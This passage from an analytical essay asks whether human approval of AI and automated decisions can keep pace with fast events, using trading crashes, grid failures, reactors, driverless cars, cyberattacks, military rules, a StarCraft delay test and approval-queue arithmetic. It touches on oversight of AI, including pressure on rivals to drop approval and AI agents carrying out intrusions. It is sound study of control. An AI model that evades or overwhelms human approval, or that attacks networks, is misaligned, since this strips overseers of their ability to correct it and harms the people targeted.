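The last part of the fall was much too fast for people to respond to. Duffy (2010), who then chaired CME Group, the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1% of the contract's value, in about 500 milliseconds. The exchange's software detected the fall and automatically paused trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that when trading resumed, the pressure to sell had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price then began to recover.

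A five-second trading pause doesn't give a person time to analyse a crash, but buyers and their programs can use it to make new offers. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses on other markets.

The people at the fund had far more than five seconds to intervene. Their program had been selling for 13 minutes before the final plunge, and they could have stopped it at any point. Its trades were within what they had authorised in advance, but they had not set the most important limit, a lowest acceptable price.

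In the market for individual shares, waiting for people did harm. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before trading resumed. With so many buyers gone at once, the remaining orders were filled at absurd prices, and some shares of well-known companies sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. A pause is much safer when it stops everyone, and in June the SEC approved a rule that halts a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

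### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People at the American broker Knight Capital were watching when its system went wrong, but they could not find the fault in time. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because of a later change, that code could not detect when it had filled an order, so when trading opened on 1 August, the server sent the same orders over and over. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

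That is about 1,500 trades and $170,000 per second, so nobody could have approved the trades individually. But the staff needed to make only one decision, to disconnect the system. Senior employees saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. At that rate, an automatic stop would have acted within the first second.

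Knight's technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started to run the old code too. The technicians had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's staff had also missed a warning. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the disabled code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

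Knight had much more time for human approval than the speed of the trades suggests. If a manager had ordered a shutdown five minutes after the opening, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate, a ninth of the actual loss. Knight also had days to approve the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check could have revealed the missed server.

AI has done little so far to change this. In April 2025, when markets were already too fast for people to approve trades one by one, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis. It also thought a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and help cause them. These concerns are about how the programs might behave rather than their speed.

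### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power in less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers them at greater length.

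The panel found many causes, but the central one was excessively high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some energy, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing any work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage and supplying it raises the voltage, so operators must keep the two in balance.

Operators had time to act in the half hour before the collapse. Between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines. The swings died down, but these measures also raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during the swings, operators had disconnected some of Spain's shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 the grid seemed calm again, with about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity connected.

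| Time | What happened | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points on the grid | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) | 76 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 megawatts) | 77 to 78 |
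| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | 84 |

The unused shunt reactors could have helped to hold the voltage down, but operators had to decide to connect them and then switch them by hand, and they did not have time. The whole collapse could also have happened between two scheduled runs of the software that helps operators judge the state of a grid. That software typically runs every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers it, according to EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry.

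After the transformer disconnected, only automatic equipment was fast enough to act, and much of it made things worse. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets dangerously high, to protect their machinery. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage further and caused others to disconnect. Some disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

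The emergency systems in both countries then cut off customers automatically, as designed. But their designers had planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting off customers does little against high voltage and can even raise it, because much of the customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that engineers gave the fast work in the Spanish grid to narrow automatic tools. The case gives less support to their confidence that engineers are good at building such tools. The panel mostly recommends more and better automation, including automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that adjust to the voltage automatically, and emergency systems that respond to rapid voltage changes. ENTSO-E says these solutions are already technically feasible.

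People decide which of these changes to make, and they have much longer than 57 seconds. The panel found that a grid failure in southeast Europe in 2024 had very similar causes, so operators elsewhere had a warning months beforehand. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, denies any failure on its part and says it has carried out or is carrying out many of the recommendations, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Restoring power was also mainly a human job. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid in isolation failed, and crews had to supply those regions from neighbouring ones, but the whole transmission grid was working again by about four the next morning.

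### Nuclear reactors

Reactors are a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor, partly because their designers have slowed the process down. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, and a generation takes an average time g, then after a time t the reactor's power has grown by a factor of

k^(t / g)

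Most neutrons appear at once and cause the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all of them did, a reactor with k at 1.001 would go through 10,000 generations a second, and its power would rise about 22,000-fold in that second. No operator and hardly any machine could control it. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium appear roughly 13 seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds, so the same reactor gains only a little over 1% in power each second.

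Designers make sure that the chain reaction always depends on the late neutrons in normal operation, so operators can change the power over minutes or hours. If a fault pushes power, pressure or temperature past a limit, an automatic system releases the control rods without operator approval, usually once at least two sensors have detected this. In the common pressurised-water reactor, the rods fall into the core in two or three seconds and stop the chain reaction.

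A nuclear reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down because its fuel keeps giving off heat. The heat starts at about 6% or 7% of the full-power level, which is more than 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and falls to about 1.5% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Pumps and valves must start working within seconds or minutes to carry the heat away, but decisions about cooling continue for days.

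Nuclear reactor designers plan for a period without human action. In Germany and Britain, they have generally followed a thirty-minute rule, under which the reactor must stay safe for the first half hour of an accident without anyone intervening. Operators may still step in sooner, but the safety case can't depend on it. American practice allows shorter periods for some actions if the plant's owner can show, for instance in simulator trials, that the crew completes them in time. The AP1000, the type built at Vogtle, can cool its core for 72 hours without operators or outside power because it relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps.

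The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania helps explain the caution. The reactor shut down automatically about eight seconds after the trouble began, and emergency pumps started on their own after about two minutes. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators believed from their instruments that the reactor had too much water. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut back the flow from the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before someone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted.

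The automatic systems had correctly handled the part that required speed, but the operators then overrode them. The operators had hours to correct this mistake, so a lack of thinking time was not the main problem. More than a hundred alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and no instrument showed directly whether the valve was open. If a crew doesn't need to act for half an hour, they have time to find out what is wrong, but they may still not know which instruments to trust.

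### Drivers and remote assistants

A driver may have little more than a second to respond to a hazard. If a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car must start braking within 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds, because it needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard on dry road. A remote supervisor would have to receive the picture, understand it and send an answer within that time.

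Even a person in the driving seat is usually too slow if the car has been driving itself. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Those figures come largely from drivers who knew they had to react quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested drivers in a simulator with no emergency and let them take over when they felt ready, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

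Drivers also need time to steer well after they put their hands on the wheel. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering became steady.

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways, requires the car to involve the driver only when there is enough warning time. If the system can foresee that it will need the driver, for example at the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough for a safe handover. The driver then has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

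Cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can contact a remote worker, called a fleet response agent, when they encounter something confusing. If a road is closed off with cones, for instance, the worker might look through the car's cameras and indicate which lane is open or suggest a path. Waymo says the car remains in control throughout. It keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and it can reject a suggestion it assesses as unsafe.

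This nearly reverses the usual approval arrangement, since the person advises and the machine decides. It works because the questions the worker answers can wait. A row of cones will still mean the same thing a minute later, and the car can slow down or stop while it waits for an answer, but it has to react to the pedestrian immediately. People at Waymo also decide where and in what weather the cars may drive, and which version of the software they run.

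Stopping to ask can cause harm. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm first. Each request was easy to answer, and on an ordinary day the delay would barely have mattered. But the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests arrived together that some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo then said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

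### Deadlines older than AI

Engineers handed decisions to fast automatic devices long before modern AI. Fuses have cut off dangerous currents since the nineteenth century. On 2 December 1942, the day Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first ran a nuclear reactor, an automatic safety rod dropped into it because someone had set the limit too low. Airbags, on sale since the 1970s, inflate within about a twentieth of a second of a crash. These devices, which don't think in the ordinary sense, have to act quickly because currents, neutrons and colliding cars move quickly.

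Trading fits this explanation only in part. The E-Mini's half-second plunge and the races in London both consisted of decisions by other programs. Aquilina and colleagues note that firms used to measure those races in thousandths of a second and now use millionths or even billionths. Faster machines made the process itself faster. The exchange's rule rewarded speed, and each firm's improvement left the others less time. If the programs had been slower, people would have had longer to decide.

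Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that fast tasks are rare, but we can't confirm that from four systems known for being fast. Even in these systems, people had days or years to make the decisions with the most lasting effects: whether to give a selling program a price limit, who should check an installation, and at what voltage a solar plant disconnects. In several cases they still decided badly. People also lost control where a limit had been set but could not stop anything, as with Knight's $2 million limit.

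More capable AI may change how much people want machines to do within the fast part. The Spanish grid needs only ordinary automatic control to switch its shunt reactors. In the 57 seconds before the transformer disconnected, a very capable AI might have studied the entire grid and worked out which plants, lines and cities to cut off to save the rest. No operator could have checked such a plan in time. A grid company could easily authorise an AI in advance to connect shunt reactors, because the effect is well understood and easy to reverse. Authorising it to black out a city would give it much more power, and the company would have to decide before knowing which city the AI would choose.

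## What happens when an opponent or competitor sets the pace?

Unlike a physical fault such as the high voltage in the Spanish grid, an opponent can choose to act when the people who might stop the action are least able to respond. On Thursday, 4 February 2016, thieves with access to the systems of Bangladesh's central bank began ordering 35 transfers, worth almost $1 billion, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The weekend was Friday and Saturday in Bangladesh and Saturday and Sunday in New York, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, where most of the stolen money went.

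Opponents can interfere with nearly every term in the approval condition, A + H + X ≤ N + W. They can shorten the warning time N by hiding their preparations, shorten the action window W by choosing a quick attack, and lengthen the approval time H by giving the approver confusing evidence. If attackers learn that a port's commander needs ten minutes to authorise a shot, they can plan an attack that takes nine, even though ten minutes might have been enough to deal with an accident.

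### The part of the wait that automation cannot remove

In a contest, the world time E has a physical part F, such as flight, transport or signal delay, and a part O in which the opponent decides what to do. If automation makes the opponent's decisions s times faster, the wait becomes

E = F + O / s

which never falls below F. Two people who play chess by post might wait three days for each letter and spend two days on each move. A player then waits eight days for a reply: three for the letter out, two for the opponent's thinking and three for the letter back. If the opponent switches to a chess computer, the wait falls to six days. If they play by email, it falls from two days to about a second.

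The table shows how much this matters to someone who takes ten minutes to approve each move. It assumes that the opponent must see the result of one move before making the next, and that a human opponent takes ten minutes to decide while an AI takes one second.

| Opponent's move | Physical part (F) | Human opponent's moves in ten minutes | AI opponent's moves in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a signal by optical fibre from London to New York and get one back | 0.06 seconds | 1 | 566 |
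| Fire a ballistic missile at a target 300 km away | About 5 minutes | 0.7 | 2 |
| Sail a warship 9,000 km at 20 knots | About 10 days | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

Thinking faster barely helps an AI admiral, who must still wait for ships to sail, but it greatly speeds up an AI intruder in a computer network. An opponent can sometimes shorten physical delays too, by basing missiles closer or buying faster ships. Trading firms have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on straighter cables and radio links that save a few thousandths of a second. But such changes take money and construction, and other people can often notice them in advance.

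### Cyberattacks and slow repairs

The security company CrowdStrike uses "breakout time" for the time intruders take to get from the first computer they control in a network to a second. Defenders want to isolate the first computer before then. The average breakout time fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 48 minutes in its 2025 report and 29 minutes in its 2026 report (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*). The fastest breakout CrowdStrike (2026) observed in 2025 took 27 seconds. If a program notices an average intrusion after ten minutes and needs one minute to isolate the computer, a person has 18 minutes to approve the isolation, but in the 27-second case nobody would have time to open the request.

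CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, first described the 27 seconds as machine speed, but in September 2026 he called it human speed with better tools. AI agents are faster. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour, while agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent tried a new approach 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first. Amazon recorded another agent completing an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes 42 seconds.

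CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if customers worry about them. Its rival Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and objectives (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Most attackers are therefore not yet using the speed already available to them.

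Some attackers, such as spies, prefer to move slowly because it attracts less attention. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. The report also found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Much of that gain came from preparation, which doesn't require anyone to think faster.

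The defenders' own times are much longer. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, and let AI agents carry out the rest of the attack. The institute reported taking 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and nine more hours to contain it. The volunteers had to meet in person. An hour for one of them to approve the containment plan would have been less than 4% of the total. A company with staff on duty all night would respond sooner, so the same hour would be a larger share of its response time.

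Attackers and defenders also race when someone announces a flaw in widely used software. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its first use in an attack, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked started within a week. Mandiant's average for 2025 was minus seven days, because attackers were often using a flaw before the developer had released a fix. The security company VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 (VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). The figures probably differ mainly because Rapid7 counted 43 serious, newly exploited flaws, while VulnCheck included older and slower cases. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used almost a quarter of the flaws it counted by the day of publication.

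Organisations then take weeks or months to install the repair. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon's yearly study found a median of 43 days, up from 32 (Tenable, 2026, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*). Even 43 days is about 14 times Rapid7's three days. The American government now tells its agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. A manager who takes an hour to approve such a repair uses about 1.4% of that time, so most of the delay must come from other steps, such as finding the affected machines, testing the repair and agreeing when to switch systems off.

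AI has made it much faster to find software flaws, which gives the people who fix them more work. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its models to search for flaws in important software, and reports some of the results to the people who maintain open-source programs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November 2026, the project's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September. At that rate, fixing the other 4,866 flaws would take almost fifty years.

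The true number of fixes is higher. KIberblick's German article *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products, and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But Anthropic agreed in October that its human capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. It had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Skipping the check moves the work elsewhere. When the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports, 19 described no vulnerability.

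Attackers don't need this kind of checking, because they lose little when an attempt fails. A maintainer who releases a bad repair can break the program for everyone who relies on it, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. So attackers can delegate to a fast, unreliable agent long before defenders can safely do the same. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants defenders to respond with AI too. That would help them most with detection and isolation, where they have minutes to act. A company that still needs 87 days to install a repair would gain more by doing it in 80 than by saving a few seconds on each alarm.

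### How long military decisions take

The times available in war range from seconds to days:

| Decision | Approximate time available |
|---|---|
| Shoot at a supersonic missile that has just appeared over a warship's horizon | 30 seconds |
| Shoot at a subsonic one | 90 seconds |
| Launch nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land | Less than 10 minutes |
| Carry out a planned air strike | 3 days, in the usual American planning cycle |

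A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27 km away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 90 seconds, and at 850 metres a second, in just over 30. An AI on the ship can use less of that time for calculations, but it cannot make the ship's radar detect missiles beyond the horizon. A radar on an aircraft can detect them from farther away, which may add several minutes of warning.

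For planned strikes, commanders have time to ask lawyers, check recent images and change their minds, although they can still rush the review when there are many targets.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out.

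The directive exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the exemption covers weapons that select and destroy objects such as missiles to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases with people in them. It also covers weapons that defend crewed vehicles and, since 2023, drones and robotic vehicles on operations. An operator must supervise the weapons that defend bases and drones, and be able to stop them. In the military's version of advance authorisation, people decide where and when to switch the weapon on, and it then fires without further approval.

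President Trump ordered an update to these rules by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could endanger American and allied forces if it cut testing short or limited commanders' judgement. Testing takes months and happens before any attack, so an enemy's missile speed is no reason to shorten it.

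A human approval step can also fail to stop a mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The jet's identification signal was not working. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

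The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But if the jet had been a missile, waiting might have killed them. They had a one-minute deadline because the system had mistaken the jet for a missile, and they had little besides its classification to judge the threat by. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which made it harder to ask anyone else.

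### Nuclear warning

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the launch within a minute or so, but radars cannot confirm it until the missile rises above their horizon. Officers must then assess the evidence and reach the president, and the launch crews need several minutes to carry out an order. By common estimates, the president has less than ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave almost no time for a decision.

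Faster analysis would give the president more time, as it did for the operator of the overflowing tank, but part of the assessment is waiting for evidence. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, though he wasn't sure, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Ground radar later detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, so a faster computer would have produced the same false alarm sooner.

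The deadline also depends on how a country keeps its weapons. A president must decide within minutes only if the country's missiles might be destroyed in their silos. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find, and says they are normally at several days' notice to fire. Its prime minister would not have to respond before an enemy's missiles landed, however quickly they arrived.

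In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to human control of nuclear weapons. The American commitment includes control of actions that are critical to informing the president's decisions about their use. In December 2024 Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions. A month earlier Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the three Western governments' commitments nor the agreement between Biden and Xi. None of these commitments lets one country inspect another's command systems or guarantees the decision-maker a minimum amount of time.

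### A test with StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, a computer war game, players build bases and armies in real time. In 2024 Lester Leong used it to test how much delay a language model can tolerate when an opponent keeps moving. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, received a written summary of the game and took 6.15 seconds on average to reply with a list of orders. Leong added a further delay to each response and ran ten games at each length of delay against the game's weakest built-in opponent, which follows simple rules and reacts at once.

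| Added delay | Extra seconds per response | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 6.2 | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 12.3 | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 18.5 | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 24.6 | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 30.8 | 0 of 10 |

The extra seconds could equally represent the time a supervisor takes to read each list of orders. A 12-second review would have made little difference, but a half-minute review would have lost every game. Even at the longest delays, the orders were still sensible. In one losing game, the model correctly identified the need for more troops against an attack on its base, but the situation had changed by the time its orders arrived. Moderate delays probably did so little harm because earlier orders waited in a queue and kept running in the meantime.

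Ten games per setting are too few to tell 10 wins from 9, but the fall from 10 to 0 is far too large to be chance. The test also used only one model, which was already old at the time, and one very weak opponent. Against a stronger opponent, at the fifth of the game's levels, the model won about half its games when the game paused for it to think and none when the game kept running.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the model had never learned to play slowly. A slow player who knows about the delay can build defences that fire on their own, and concentrate on the economy and long-term strategy. The test therefore makes slowness look more damaging than it has to be. Leong hoped that people could supervise an AI by slowing it down, and Gwern's main worry was that such a test could make a slow AI seem safer than it is. But the objection also supports the case for human approval, since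 an organisation that knows its approver takes half a minute can plan around the delay. Gwern suggested training players from scratch in a much simpler game, at many different speeds, and measuring how many actions one side gets for each action of the other. Leong replied that newer models might work out a slower strategy by reasoning, without special training.

Later tests have put better models under time pressure. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the fighting game Street Fighter and on trading in a simulated market. The best balance between speed and quality varied by task, and a smaller, less accurate model could beat a larger one by answering sooner. The AWAIT robotics tests from November 2026 use much newer models, but in a task like heating milk, no opponent responds when the robot hesitates. None of these experiments had a real person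 approving moves against an AI opponent.

Some contests depend more on good decisions than on speed. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar program ranked above 99.8% of active human StarCraft II players, although its designers limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, about as many as a fast human player makes. It won mostly by making better decisions. The larger a player's lead in skill, the longer it can wait for approval and still win, but two equally good players have no lead to offset a delay.

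### If every rival delegates to AI

The slow-world argument depends on the assumption that faster thinking does not by itself speed up events, which is false when the events are mostly other machines' decisions. If every bank, army and company lets an AI act without approval, each will deal mostly with fast-thinking machines, and O / s becomes tiny for everyone. In any contest that involves little physical action, the fastest thinker then sets the pace again, and a person who wants to approve each move is at the same disadvantage as the supervisor in the StarCraft game. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because no single organisation can avoid the problem by being patient.

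Rivals may end up there even if all of them would prefer not to. Suppose two sides compete for something worth 100. If they are equally fast, each expects to get 50. If only one of them drops human approval, it is faster and takes everything, but unreviewed mistakes cost it 20. One side's expected results are:

| | The rival keeps approval | The rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps approval** | 50 | 0 |
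| **This side drops approval** | 80 | 30 |

Each side does better by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up with 30 each instead of 50. But that depends on how much speed is worth. If the faster side gains only 5 at the slower side's expense, a side that drops approval gets 35 instead of 50 when its rival keeps approval, and 30 instead of 45 when its rival drops it. Both sides then do best to keep it. In general, a side does better by dropping approval only if the gain from being faster is greater than the expected harm from the extra mistakes.

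In many cases, the physical part of world time is long enough to allow human approval. Ships take ten days to cross an ocean however fast two navies make decisions, so an admiral can take an hour over the order to sail. In a computer network, signals take only hundredths of a second, so the objection is correct about moves made during an attack.

Even in a network, though, defenders control the system under attack and can build delays into it. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a customer's data would slow an intruder as well as a careless agent, provided the intruder cannot switch it off. In the Bangladesh theft, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York carried out five of the 35 transfers and held the other 30, worth about $850 million, for review. This was partly because of luck, as some of the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also part of the name of a company under sanctions.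 The thieves could not hurry the review and never got that money.

### Agreements to slow down

Rivals can also agree to give each other more time. In 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes, a third of the time an intercontinental missile takes. The Soviet Union had its own medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. In 1987 the two governments agreed to ban all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors could count the missiles and visit the bases. The treaty removed some of the fastest ways to strike without restricting how quickly either side made decisions. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

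A promise about software is much harder to check, and so harder to rely on, than one about things rivals can observe, such as where missiles stand or how far apart forces stay. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could see whether the other had kept its word. An agreement that a person will approve every attack has the same weakness. A government could show visitors a control room with an approval button, then change a setting after they leave.

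In markets, a regulator can impose one speed on all competitors, for instance by making stock exchanges process orders in batches, so traders don't have to trust each other. No comparable authority can do this for nuclear-armed states or criminals.

### Commercial rivals

Most companies have more time to respond to a competitor than a share trader or a missile crew has to respond to an opponent. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied large American websites that sold the same allergy medicines. Some changed their prices within hours and others only once a week. The fast sellers probably gained from their speed, but the slower ones still had customers even though they charged more. A weekly seller has days to approve a new price, but will lose some sales if it uses them all.

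Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2024 that each day of delay for a new drug costs about $500,000 in lost sales on average. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx. An extra day of review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a mistake that expensive by only about one in 10,000. A faster rival does not change this calculation much, unless both companies are about to apply for the same patent, which goes to whoever files first. A day's delay can then lose the patent, so the company should get its approvals before the application is ready.

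Delays add up if a company needs approval at every step and its rival needs none. One day lost in a year is a delay of 0.3%, but a hundred one-day approvals in sequence put the company more than three months behind. The company could combine requests or keep only the approvals that catch the worst mistakes.

Companies and governments also act on what they believe about their rivals, and they can be wrong. During the Second World War, American and British scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would have one first. The German army had given up the attempt in 1942, but the Allies found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944. By then their own project was so far advanced that few people wanted to stop it. An AI company that thinks a competitor is a week behind may skip a two-week review, even if the competitor is really a year behind.

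## Can the number of decisions overwhelm approval even when each can wait?

Even a company with no rivals can run out of time to review its AI's requests if there are too many. Slow physical processes limit how fast one project moves, but not how many projects run at once. If a mouse experiment takes a month however fast the AI thinks, a scientist overseeing one experiment gets about one request a month. If the AI plans 10,000 such experiments at once, the scientist gets more than 330 requests a day. The AI can make more requests if it thinks faster, because it finishes each plan sooner and can start another, or if many copies of it plan at the same time.

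AI doesn't have to be especially capable to overwhelm human approval with decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them. They don't estimate how many would be enough, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate for approval.

### How the queue grows

Approval load is the number of requests that arrive per hour divided by the number the approvers can handle per hour. An approver who takes five minutes over a request, on average, can handle 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random times and some take much longer than others, the mean time from request to answer, in hours, is

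H = 1 / (m − r)

where m is the number the approver can handle per hour and r is the number that arrive.

| Requests per hour | Approval load (u) | Mean time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 7 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | The queue grows without limit |

The eleventh request each hour adds only five minutes of work but doubles the average wait. Approvers can't use earlier idle time to answer later requests, so a queue that forms at 92% load takes a long time to clear. Some requests also wait much longer than average. At ten requests an hour, about one in seven takes more than an hour to answer, so a decision with a one-hour action window would sometimes lapse even though the average wait looks safe.

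The formula overstates the delay if all requests take the same time to review. If each took exactly five minutes, the average time from request to decision would be 17.5 minutes at ten requests an hour and 32.5 minutes at eleven. The formula understates the delay if requests arrive in bursts, as they did when the San Francisco power cut caused many Waymo cars to send requests for help at once.

It also assumes that the approver spends five minutes on each request however long the queue gets. Real approvers can keep the queue short by reading less of each request, but their approvals then become worthless.

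### A thousand slow laboratories

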